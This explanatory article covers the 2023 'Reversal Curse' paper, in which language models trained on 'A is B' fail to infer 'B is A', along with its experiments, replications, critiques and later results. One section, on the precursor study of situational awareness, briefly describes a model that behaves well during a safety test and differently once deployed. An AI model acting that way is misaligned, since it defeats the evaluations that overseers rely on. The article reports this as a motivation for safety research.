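# The Reversal Curse: the 2023 paper on why language models that learn "A is B" fail to infer "B is A"

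## What the paper claimed and where it came from

The reversal curse is a failure of generalisation in large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has learned a fact only in the order "A is B" does not become more likely to produce A when given B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the effect with the first woman in space. If a model's training text contains the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", which puts the name before the description, the model may correctly answer who Valentina Tereshkova was. It will fail when asked who the first woman to travel to space was, though a person who had learned the sentence could answer both questions.

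Tereshkova is only an illustration, because ordinary writing about a famous person gives the name and description in both orders, often within a single document. A model that has seen both orders doesn't need to infer one from the other. The claim concerns facts that the training text gives in one order only. To ensure this, the authors invented facts about fictitious people and trained models on them. They also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's model, about the parents of real celebrities.

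### Facts in training and facts in the prompt

The models are autoregressive, meaning they learn by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At every position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did follow. With the Tereshkova sentence, this raises the probability of "the first woman to travel to space" after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the description in that sentence.

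Training on a sentence that gives a name *n* and then a description *d* raises P(*d* | *n*), the probability of the description given the name. Whether it also raises P(*n* | *d*) has to be tested by experiment. Bayes' rule doesn't settle the question, because it relates the two conditional probabilities for a single joint event, and to a language model "name, then description" and "description, then name" are two different strings, each with its own probability. Raising the first probability need not raise the second.

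Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They can then train it further on a smaller, chosen set, which is called fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 because pretraining a model would have cost too much.

The reversal curse affects only facts a model learned in training, not facts given in the prompt. A fact in the prompt, or "in-context", is available word for word while the model answers, whereas a fact from training has to be recovered from the model's parameters. The authors checked this by putting each invented statement into the prompt in one order, together with three solved examples, and asking GPT-3 for the other order. They tried four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Every size scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one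 of them. Three solved examples make the task fairly easy, and some of the success may come from copying the pattern. Still, the models can reverse such sentences, so not knowing how to do it doesn't explain their failure after training.

### The claim in exact terms

Formally, the claim is that after a model is trained on "*n* is *d*", the probability P(*n* | *d*) it assigns to the correct name is no higher than P(*n*ᵣ | *d*), where *n*ᵣ is a random name.

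This is a stronger claim than "the model answers wrongly". Training could raise the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which would be weak generalisation, and the model could still answer wrongly. The authors claim that not even this weak generalisation occurs. Fine-tuning on a set of invented names may make all of them more likely, whatever the prompt, so comparing the model before and after training could show a gain for the right name that had nothing to do with its description. The authors instead compared the right name with a random name from the same fine-tuning set, which would share in any such gain.

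The failure occurs in both directions. A model whose training data states the fact only as "the first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova" also has trouble going from the name to the description. The authors wrote that models do not reverse a fact "automatically", which allows that other ways of training might work. They limited the claim to autoregressive models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, and left open whether other kinds behave the same way.

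### Deduction or meta-learning

Berglund and colleagues offered two accounts of what goes wrong. The first is that a model trained on a sentence fails to make a one-step logical deduction from it. Identity is symmetric, so A = B implies B = A. If Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Tereshkova. A traditional knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, preserves this symmetry.

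The authors called that a simplification. Nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because language models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true. A model might in some sense have deduced "B is A" and still assign that sentence a low probability.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, under the title *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. A reader there called Dweomite raised a more basic objection to the word "logical". In English, "A is B" does not imply "B is A". For example, "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, replied that each description in the first experiment is meant to pick out one individual, so "is" does express identity. Dweomite then granted that a good enough model ought to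 manage such reversals, but doubted that people manage them by any general rule. Dweomite thought people more likely know many narrow patterns, such as one for monarchs and their peoples and another for composers and their works. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the paper's title, since "A is B" covers far more of English than the experiments do, but it does not cast doubt on the measured effect.

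The other account treats the curse as a failure of meta-learning, which is learning from past data how to learn from new data. People vary the order of their sentences, so a body of text that contains "*n* is *d*" is more likely than chance to contain "*d* is *n*". The authors state this formally. Let *D* be the distribution of the training text. Take names and descriptions that each occur in *D*, and pair them at random to get *n* with *d* and *n*′ with *d*′. If "*n* = *d*" appears in *D*, then P_D(*d* = *n*) > P_D(*d*′ = *n*′). That is, the reversed sentence is more probable for the pair that has already appeared in forward order. A model that had learned this regularity during pretraining would raise the probability of the reversed sentence when trained on a new fact in forward order, but the models in the experiments did not.

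In the forum discussion, another author extended the argument to relations other than identity. "A mothered B" does not imply "B mothered A", but it gives a reader reason to expect sentences in which B comes before A, such as "B knows A". A useful learner would form at least that loose association from B to A, and the experiments suggest that language models do not.

The meta-learning account looks like the safer of the two, because it requires no view about what a model believes and makes a prediction about a measurable quantity. But it depends on a premise about how often the two orders occur together, which the authors based on how people write, without giving a count. In the first version they wrote that the reverse sentence was "more likely" to appear, and in the final version they changed this to "intuitively more likely".

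### A by-product of work on situational awareness

The same seven people, joined by Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, had come across the effect in an earlier project. In *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), they asked whether a model can pass a test after fine-tuning on a written description of it, with no worked examples and no description in the prompt. They called this ability out-of-context reasoning, meaning the use of facts from training that are not in the prompt. They regarded it as a building block of situational awareness, by which they meant that a model knows it is a model and can tell whether it is being tested or deployed. Such a model could recall what it had learned about a safety test, behave well during the test, and act differently once deployed.

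The study used seven fictitious chatbots, each with its own task. One, named Pangolin, answers in German. After fine-tuning on the descriptions, GPT-3 had to answer questions as Pangolin would, from prompts that never mentioned German. When the training data repeated a single descriptive sentence many times, accuracy across the seven tasks reached at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the authors attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by an alias, such as the name of its maker, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best score in that version was 9%.

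Berglund and colleagues discussed reversal near the end of *Taken out of context*, in a list of limitations, where they considered why paraphrases help. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict the name when prompted for that year's mayor. More generally, they wrote, training on *a* = *b* does not increase P(*b* = *a*). They named this the "Curse of Reversal" and suggested shuffling the order of items in the training data, much as image researchers use spatial symmetries to enlarge their data sets.

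Some of the paraphrases may already have reversed the order of the key words. One rewording of "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the language before the name. In the comments on Berglund and colleagues' forum post, Evans agreed that the paraphrases most likely varied the order, but doubted that this alone explained the improvement. The group had not tested whether it did.

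Evans also explained there why such a narrow failure deserved its own paper. The earlier study had shown that models could combine information from separate training documents to produce behaviour they had never seen demonstrated, without writing out any reasoning for an overseer to read. If models can do that, it helps to know which inferences they cannot make. Evans was less interested in reversal itself than in which out-of-context inferences are possible, which ones occur in practice, and how they might relate to deception or to goals that no developer intended. Other teams found the same effect at about the same time.

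### Authors, versions and venues

According to the contribution statement in *The Reversal Curse*, Asa Cooper Stickland of New York University and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context*. They also designed and implemented the initial version of Experiment 3, which tests whether models can reverse instructions. Lukas Berglund of Vanderbilt University designed and implemented Experiment 1, on the invented people, and Experiment 2, on the celebrities, and did much of the writing. Meg Tong, an independent researcher, implemented an unpublished variant of Experiment 2. Max Kaufmann of the UK AI Safety Institute helped design the figures, and Tomasz Korbak of the University of Sussex gave feedback on the text and the code. Evans, at the University of Oxford, managed the project and wrote a significant part of the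 paper. Evans and Balesni also contributed to an information hazard review, a check on whether publishing a result could do harm.

The paper's wording changed between its first version, in September 2023, and its last, in May 2024. In the first abstract, the authors used Olaf Scholz, the ninth Chancellor of Germany, as their example and wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". They ended with the celebrity results, which they said showed "a failure of logical deduction" probably caused by the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues took the paper, with that abstract, to workshops at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. They presented a poster at Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, and *The Reversal Curse* was also on the programme of I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on the failures of large models.

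In the version published in the proceedings of ICLR 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) replaced Scholz with Tereshkova as the example in the abstract and removed both phrases about logical deduction. They kept the statement that models fail to generalise a common pattern in their training text. They also added a sentence saying that a model can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in the prompt. The version of May 2024 has the same changes.

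The changes to the abstract brought it into line with what the authors had argued from the start. In the introduction on LessWrong, they had already called the framing in terms of logical deduction a simplification, offered the meta-learning account, and noted that GPT-4 reverses a fact in its prompt "perfectly well". Someone who read only the first abstract would have seen a flat claim that the models fail at logic, without the qualifications that came a page later.

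## Fine-tuning experiments on invented facts

Berglund and colleagues ran two of their three experiments on invented material so they could control the order in which a model saw each fact. Experiment 1 used fictional people, and Experiment 3 used arbitrary rules for answering questions.

### Experiment 1: fictitious celebrities

GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The pairs were divided at random into three subsets of 30 facts each. In the name-first subset, every training sentence gives the name before the description, and the description-first subset reverses this order. The third subset gives each fact in both orders, in separate documents.

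GPT-4 also produced 30 paraphrases of each fact by filling in templates that kept the order of the original sentence. The full set contained 3,600 documents, each a short sentence about one person. Each one-order subset had 900 documents, and the subset with both orders had 1,800.

The authors included the both-orders subset to help the models generalize, and never tested them on the people in it. A model trained on descriptions of 30 people in both orders might learn that facts in this dataset are reversible and apply that to the other 60 people. Pretraining had presumably exposed the models to the same pattern already, but the authors thought a model might treat synthetic facts differently from ordinary ones.

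They then fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service and tested it on ten prompts per fact, with wordings it had not seen in training. Some prompts were questions ("Who is ...?") and others were unfinished sentences ("Hailed as ..."). The correct answer to a forward prompt is the item that came second in the training text, and the correct answer to a reverse prompt is the item that came first. The researchers took the model's most probable answer to each prompt and measured exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that exactly match the expected text. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, they averaged the results over several training runs.

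| Order in the training text | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The reverse scores are more puzzling because they are lower than the 3.3% expected from picking one of a subset's 30 names at random.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) and found a likely reason. They gave the model a description and compared the probabilities of four names, one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always gave a higher probability to names that had come after a description in training, regardless of the description in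 the question. Names from the name-first subset had never come after a description, so the model always gave them a lower probability.

If GPT-3 behaved in the same way, its accuracy was near zero both because it had no usable link from the description to the right name and because it strongly tended to finish such sentences with certain other names. Half of those other names would have come from the both-orders subset, which the researchers had added to help.

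### The log-probability test

Berglund and colleagues compared log-probabilities, which could detect weak generalisation that exact-match scores can't show. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives a piece of text, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they gave the model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the right name. They did the same for a wrong name chosen at random. Each training run produced 30 values for right names and 30 for wrong ones.

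In one run of the largest model, the right names had an average log-probability of −10.47 and the random names −10.28, so the right name was, if anything, slightly less likely than a wrong one. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. A paired t-test, which compares the two averages fact by fact, gave a p-value of 0.81, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 81% of the time if there were no real difference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of values instead of the averages, gave a p-value of 0.59.

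*The Reversal Curse* reports both tests for 12 models, three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3, and finds no significant difference between the right names and random ones in any of them. One of the runs at 175 billion parameters had averages far below the others, at −19.49 for the right names and −18.79 for the random ones. This would have made a comparison between runs misleading, but within that run the difference was still not significant.

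The tests found no significant difference, but with only 30 facts they could have missed a weak effect. This is less of a concern because the random name had the higher average in 11 of the 12 runs, including the one with the lowest p-value, 0.07. The runs aren't independent, since they all used the same 30 facts, but even a weak association from description to name should have made the correct name's average higher.

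### Attempts to produce a reversal

Readers can object to a negative result by saying that the experimenters should have trained the model differently. In the comments on Berglund and colleagues' forum post, one author explained that they had been looking for a set-up in which a model infers the reverse without seeing any document in that order. Training on reversed text does work, but then the model doesn't need to infer the reverse.

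Berglund and colleagues first tried 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and batch size (how many documents go into one update) on the smallest GPT-3, which has 350 million parameters. They tried another 12 on Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of these runs. They then used the best settings from the small GPT-3 for all the larger GPT-3 models, and model size made no difference.

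More data didn't help either. With 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each, or 40,000 documents in total, reverse accuracy was 0.0% for both name-first and description-first facts. Forward accuracy was 99.9% for description-first facts but only 9.8% for name-first facts, perhaps because the more varied phrasing made exact matches rarer. This was a single run on the smallest model, so it is weak evidence about how a large model would perform with that much text.

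"The Reversal Curse" also reports an experiment with prompt tuning on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1. This method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short series of numerical vectors placed before the text. The experiment trained these vectors on 30 variations of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, then measured how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after descriptions of other people. It did equally well in both cases. Because prompt tuning can't change what is stored in the model, this failure is weaker evidence about ordinary training than the others. The comparison with other people's descriptions is still a good one, and it matters for a dispute described below.

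GPT-3's success when the fact was in the prompt also rules out some simple explanations, such as that it can't produce such unusual names. Lampinen and colleagues made that control harder by putting the whole training set into Gemini's prompt, so the model had to find the relevant sentence. Gemini still reversed the facts almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, so reversal isn't equally easy for all material even when the facts are in the prompt.

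*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports the same failure in a newer and smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. The researchers paired real-life names at random to make 100 invented couples and fine-tuned the model on the husband-and-wife relation in one direction. Accuracy in the other direction stayed at zero, and a parent-and-child version had the same result.

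### Experiment 3: reversing instructions

All of these tests use statements about who someone is or is related to. Experiment 3 uses instructions instead, so the objection that "A is B" need not imply "B is A" in English does not apply. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They turned each pair into an instruction that put either the question first ("Answer X with Y") or the answer first ("Answer with Y when you see X"), and trained separate models on each form.

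For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. These examples served the same purpose as the both-orders subset in Experiment 1. In the test, the model had to answer the questions from the other 100 pairs, for which it had seen only the instructions.

"The Reversal Curse" tested Llama-1 at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, trying 12 combinations of settings on each size and then training it five times with the best combination. When the training instructions put the question before the answer, all three sizes answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. When the answer came first, none reached 7%, and accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7% throughout training.

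Seven per cent accuracy is higher than a model would get by repeating trained answers at random. *The Reversal Curse* attributes this to the content of the questions. A question about a favourite book narrows the choice to answers that are books, so a model can sometimes guess the right one without having linked it to the question. This experiment didn't measure log-probabilities, so it can't rule out a weak link as firmly as Experiment 1 does. But even with a thousand worked examples, which is a lot of help, the models couldn't use an instruction that gave the answer first.

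### Andrew Mayne's objection

In his blog post *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023), Andrew Mayne disputed the finding based on his own training runs. He objected to the format of the researchers' data. OpenAI's service accepted each training document in two parts, a "prompt" and a "completion", and the researchers had split their sentences between the two. Mayne left the prompt empty and put the whole sentence in the completion. He also made up a book and named Tom Cruise as its author.

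Daniel Paleka summarised the outcome in the comments on Berglund and colleagues' forum post. GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT, could sometimes name Tom Cruise when given the invented description, but it could not name Uriah Hawthorne.

The split between prompt and completion could matter because some fine-tuning corrects only the model's errors on the completion. A model trained that way on "Daphne Barrington is" followed by her description would get no practice at producing her name. Its later failure to produce the name would then be unsurprising and have little to do with reversal. But an author replied that they had trained on both the prompt and the completion, as the paper's appendix states, and Paleka withdrew that part of the criticism.

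*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) independently found the same failure after fine-tuning six openly available models on the same fictitious celebrities, with the training loss computed over the whole document. Given a description and asked for the name, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% on facts presented name first in training. Training on the full sentence is evidently not enough to prevent the reversal curse.

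The author's explanation for the success with Tom Cruise was that training on a single name may make that name more likely after any prompt. Asking the fine-tuned model about a different invented book would test this. If the model names Cruise just as readily, it has only learned to say "Tom Cruise" more often. If the correct title raises the probability of his name more than other titles do, the model has learned to link that title to him. The prompt-tuning run on Daphne Barrington included this comparison, and the correct description had no advantage over others.

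The author's account would also explain why the method failed for Hawthorne. A famous name starts with a much higher probability than an invented one, so a general boost could be enough to make it the most likely answer. Paleka preferred not to draw a strong conclusion until someone had repeated the result with more names, which seems right.

Paleka raised another worry that applies to both sides. OpenAI didn't guarantee that its fine-tuning service would stay the same, and outsiders couldn't check what it did with their data. The Llama-1 results don't depend on that service, because Berglund and colleagues trained those models on a Center for AI Safety computing cluster.

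### Multiple-choice questions

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment to find out whether the models would do better if they could choose the answer from a list. They asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options, where guessing would score 25%. They left out the both-orders subset. They scored open answers by how many of the expected words appeared, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. The ranges below cover all six models.

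| Order in the training text | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

Models trained on name-first facts almost never produced the right name, but they could pick it from a list about seven times in ten. Lin and colleagues took this as a counterexample to the view that models don't understand that A and B are equivalent. Models trained on description-first facts could say who had composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but did little better than guess when they had to pick the composer's name from a list. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three made no difference to how well they chose from the list.

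Lin and colleagues propose that models begin their recall from names. The researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. On name-first facts, when the question gave a description and the options were names, the written fact had a name as its subject in 82% to 97% of cases. A model can thus answer a reverse question using only forward recall, by recalling the description that follows each of the four names and checking whether it matches. This does not work for description-first facts, because the model never learned to get from the name to the description. One model, trained on the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton.

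Lin and colleagues argue that the results can't be fully explained by a simpler mechanism, in which the model picks the name that occurred most often near the description in training. Names and descriptions occurred together just as often in the description-first subset, but the models failed there.

If models do work forward from the options, their multiple-choice scores are compatible with the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* makes a claim about the probability of a name given a description alone, but the multiple-choice prompt already includes the name. The scores do show that the models stored the fact in a usable form and lacked a way to reach it from the description. A model that uses thinking (writing intermediate text before its answer) might be able to come up with candidate names itself. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes training models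 to think on this data set.

More recent models show a similar contrast. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports GPT-5's recall as 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones across 13 models, and they were easier for nine of those models. The paper concludes that the association exists in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. I think this conclusion goes further than the evidence only if the models worked forward from the options here too, which the multiple-choice format can't rule out.

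### Facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge

Each person in Experiment 1 appears in only one fact. Lampinen and colleagues also tested facts that support one another. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that pretraining would not help. For example, dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". They then wrote 2,200 articles about the renamed categories, each 4 to 20 sentences long, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them.

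A typical test question required the model to infer "abmes include gruds" from "gruds are a type of abmes". The wrong options were plausible because each was true of something else in the hierarchy. Fine-tuning alone produced correct reversals more often than chance, which it had not done for the celebrities.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other sentences may have helped the model reach the answer another way. Suppose a model learns that birds include eagles, and has to conclude that eagles are a type of bird. If it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles to birds through wings, by association if not by logic. If so, the model didn't reverse the original sentence, and the result doesn't conflict with Experiment 1. It would also mean that the experiment with isolated facts is an unusually hard case, since most real-world facts come with many others that support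 the same conclusion.

In this setting, Gemini still reversed the facts considerably better when the articles were in its prompt than when it had only been trained on them, though the gap was smaller.

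## Tests on real people and the public reaction

In Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues tested whether the failure also occurs in models that people already use. With invented facts, they had known exactly which order a model was trained on, but they gave up that control here by using real people and doing no fine-tuning. They asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, the film and television database. GPT-4 answered 79% of these questions, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs.

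A parent may have several children, so GPT-4 could correctly name a child other than the celebrity. The researchers therefore asked each reverse question ten times, at a setting where the answers vary, and counted a success if the celebrity's name appeared at least once.

### Reading the percentages

The 79% and 33% scores have different bases. The 79% is a share of 2,000 questions, two for each celebrity. The 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 itself had supplied, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. GPT-4 therefore went from 100% to 33% on the same facts, a wider gap than the one between 79% and 33%. Over all 2,000 questions, the scores would be 79% and roughly 26%.

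The 100% is a little too high, though, because the researchers kept only the questions GPT-4 had answered correctly. That selection alone would tend to make it do worse on later questions, even the same ones reworded. But the researchers didn't use GPT-3.5 or the Llama-1 models to choose the pairs, and those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Some pairs may also be wrong. Berglund and colleagues say that a simple Google search finds these parents, but they don't report how many of GPT-4's answers they checked. A wrong parent would count as a forward success and then almost certainly as a reverse failure.

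A figure caption in the paper gives GPT-4's reverse score as 28% rather than 33%, without explaining the difference. The GPT-3.5 scores in that figure are averages over ten answers, so the 28% is probably an average too, while the 33% counts every pair that GPT-4 got right at least once. If so, GPT-4 was fairly consistent, giving the right name about 85% of the time for the pairs it could reverse at all.

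The AI news site The Decoder appears to have misreported one figure. In *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, it reported that the team found 519 facts that the model could reproduce in only one direction. But 519 is 33% of 1,573, so it is more likely the number of pairs that GPT-4 did reverse. GPT-4 would then have failed on about 1,050.

### Other possible causes of the gap

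Nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 learned from, so the researchers called their conclusions tentative and said the experiment was not a direct test of the reversal curse. They suspect that the training text seldom puts the parent first. For example, more people write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, than write about her and mention him. In that case, the 33% would consist largely of pairs that appear in the text in both orders. The researchers suggested investigating this with open models such as GPT-J and Bloom. Another team had already located the mentions of people and things in the training text of those two models, and the same method could find facts that appear in only one order.

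Privacy training might also explain some of GPT-4's failures. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, and a celebrity's parent is often a private person. When The Decoder's reporter asked GPT-4 about Pfeiffer's son, its reply was that it respected the privacy of people who aren't public figures. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 base models, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters. Those models had the same kind of gap, so privacy training can't be the whole cause. It could still be part of the cause in GPT-4, because the Llama-1 test doesn't measure how often GPT-4 withheld answers it could have given.

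The prompt may have made this worse. It included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when an answer was unknown, and one of its three solved examples used that reply for a question about Kathy Pratt's mother. The instruction probably has little effect on questions about a film star and more on questions about the star's father. The researchers warned that a slightly different prompt could raise the scores.

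In the comments on Berglund and colleagues' forum post, Andrew Clough pointed out a difference between the two questions that is unrelated to training order. Someone who hears "Tom Cruise" thinks of the most famous person with that name. No Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous in her own right, so answering the reverse question means considering the children of everyone with her name until one turns out to be famous. Surnames can help with the reverse question, because a model that knows nothing about a parent called Hemsworth can still guess the child from the surname. Berglund and colleagues expected GPT-4 to fail most reliably on less famous people whose parents have a different last name, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

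It isn't obvious how people would do on this test. The commenter jefftk predicted that they would have the same trouble as the models, because they store the fact under the celebrity's name. Caspar Oesterheld predicted that people would find it easier to get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son than the other way round, because many more people can recognise her name than can produce it. He would have preferred to test people on pairs whose items are equally familiar, unlike celebrities and their parents. Experiment 1, which uses invented names and descriptions, comes closer to that.

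### The Tom Cruise example

The paper's first figure shows GPT-4 naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother and then failing to name her son. Much of the coverage repeated the example, but it was a poor choice. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the forum comments that Cruise's mother goes by several names. A model could fail on "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" because it has learned about her mostly under another name. Greenblatt thought most of the other examples worked. One of the authors agreed that this one was a bad choice and said the team hadn't known about the names when it published. The authors had noted at the top of their forum post that GPT-4 sometimes gets this example right with a different prompt.

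The Tom Cruise example no longer works as a test for newer models, because people discussing it put the missing sentence online. Ben's Bites' *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse*, a newsletter item about the paper, printed "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as the sentence that models fail to deduce. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, an online course lesson, warns students that a model trained on text from after about September 2023 probably knows the answer. Such a model could have learned the reversed fact directly from its training text.

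A fair test needs a parent who hasn't become a well-known example of the Reversal Curse. The instructions in the forum thread are to choose a lesser-known celebrity, check that the model can name the parent, and then ask who the parent's child is in a new conversation that doesn't contain the celebrity's name.

### Newer models and facts from Wikipedia

In February 2026, researchers at Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, published a much broader test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. A question counts as forward or reverse depending on the order of the two items in the article. The researchers used web searches to find questions with more than one possible answer and dropped every fact that had such a question, which largely avoids the problem of several people sharing a name.

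The researchers wanted to separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after seeing the article up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as recalled if the model correctly answers four questions without the article, two in each direction. In each case the model makes eight attempts, and more than half of the gradable answers must be right.

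By this measure the strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25% to 33% (the body of the paper gives 26% to 34%). The definitions account for some of that difference. A model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests, both of which give it a lot of help, but it has to answer all four recall questions correctly, so a fact it can state only in the forward direction counts as not recalled.

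Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions, though not when they could choose the answer from a list. GPT-5's recall was about nine points lower in reverse, a far smaller drop than GPT-4's in Experiment 2. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the two tests also used different facts. Many subjects of Wikipedia articles appear in plenty of other text, some of which states the same fact in the other order, while few people write mainly about a celebrity's parents.

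Thinking removed most of the remaining gap. It raised GPT-5's recall by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, leaving a difference of 2 points. With thinking, the strongest models failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts. In models built to think, thinking made answers more consistent, so the researchers rejected the explanation that it merely varies the answers and so makes one of them more likely to be right. Thinking also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of facts they hadn't encoded.

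Obscurity had a larger effect than direction. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. The reverse questions in Experiment 2 all start from a person, usually an obscure one, so some of GPT-4's failures may have come from that obscurity and not from the order of the training text.

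### Proof of an old flaw?

Evans said in the forum comments that the result surprised many of the AI researchers he spoke to before publication. The press mostly presented it as a failure of reasoning. Ben's Bites called it "a serious failure" and compared 33% with 79% as if both figures came from the same set of questions. The Decoder was more careful and reported the paper's point that a model can reverse a fact within a single conversation.

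A post on the linguistics blog Language Log described the paper as one of the clearest recent arguments for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Several commenters there raised the same objection to the word "is" as Dweomite had. J.W. Brewer pointed out that the first abstract's example, that Olaf Scholz is the ninth Chancellor of Germany, is true only if the count begins with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it begins with German unification in 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert.

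Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote that he wished he had thought of the paper himself. He saw the reversal curse as an old flaw of neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had criticised such networks in the journal *Cognition*, arguing that thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand how *a* relates to *b* can also understand how *b* relates to *a*. Marcus had made a related argument in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that networks without explicit variables and operations on them can't reliably extend a universal rule beyond their training examples.

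Marcus thought this explained why GPT-4 could be trained on what must be billions of symmetrical relationships and still fail on a simple one. He asked whether anyone could really say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close.

Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, which is a problem for this argument because it means they can handle the relation in both directions. Evans had told Marcus this in messages, and Marcus reported it in his post, but replied that nobody should have to ask in a special way to get the answer. He also rejected comparisons with human memory, because people expect a calculator to be accurate whether or not they could do the sum themselves. That seems a reasonable standard for a product, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the ability to understand a relation. Failing to retrieve a stored fact is weaker evidence that this ability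 is missing.

Leo Gao, another commenter on the forum, liked the paper but warned against conclusions like Marcus's. Gao wrote that a limitation in current systems doesn't mean that machine learning can't lead to AGI, or that AGI would have the same limitation. Later results support that caution. In the 2026 Wikipedia test, GPT-5 with thinking recalled about 93% of the facts it had encoded when asked in reverse, without a search engine or other tools. The failure Marcus cited has therefore become minor for facts of this kind, though this doesn't settle whether AGI is close.

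### Recall or reasoning

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier led AI at Tesla, saw the reversal curse as one example of how language models' knowledge is much more "patchy" than people would expect, according to Ben's Bites. In his view, models learn a fact in the direction in which it occurs and may not be able to use it in others.

James Betker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* that the curse concerns looking up facts and has little to do with reasoning. On his account, a model has limited room for the information it uses to predict the next word, and it learns during training which facts are useful to load for a given prompt. Loading many facts about Tom Cruise is useful because his name occurs often, while using capacity on Mary Lee Pfeiffer helps little because hers is rare. Reasoning happens later, using whatever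 is already in the context.

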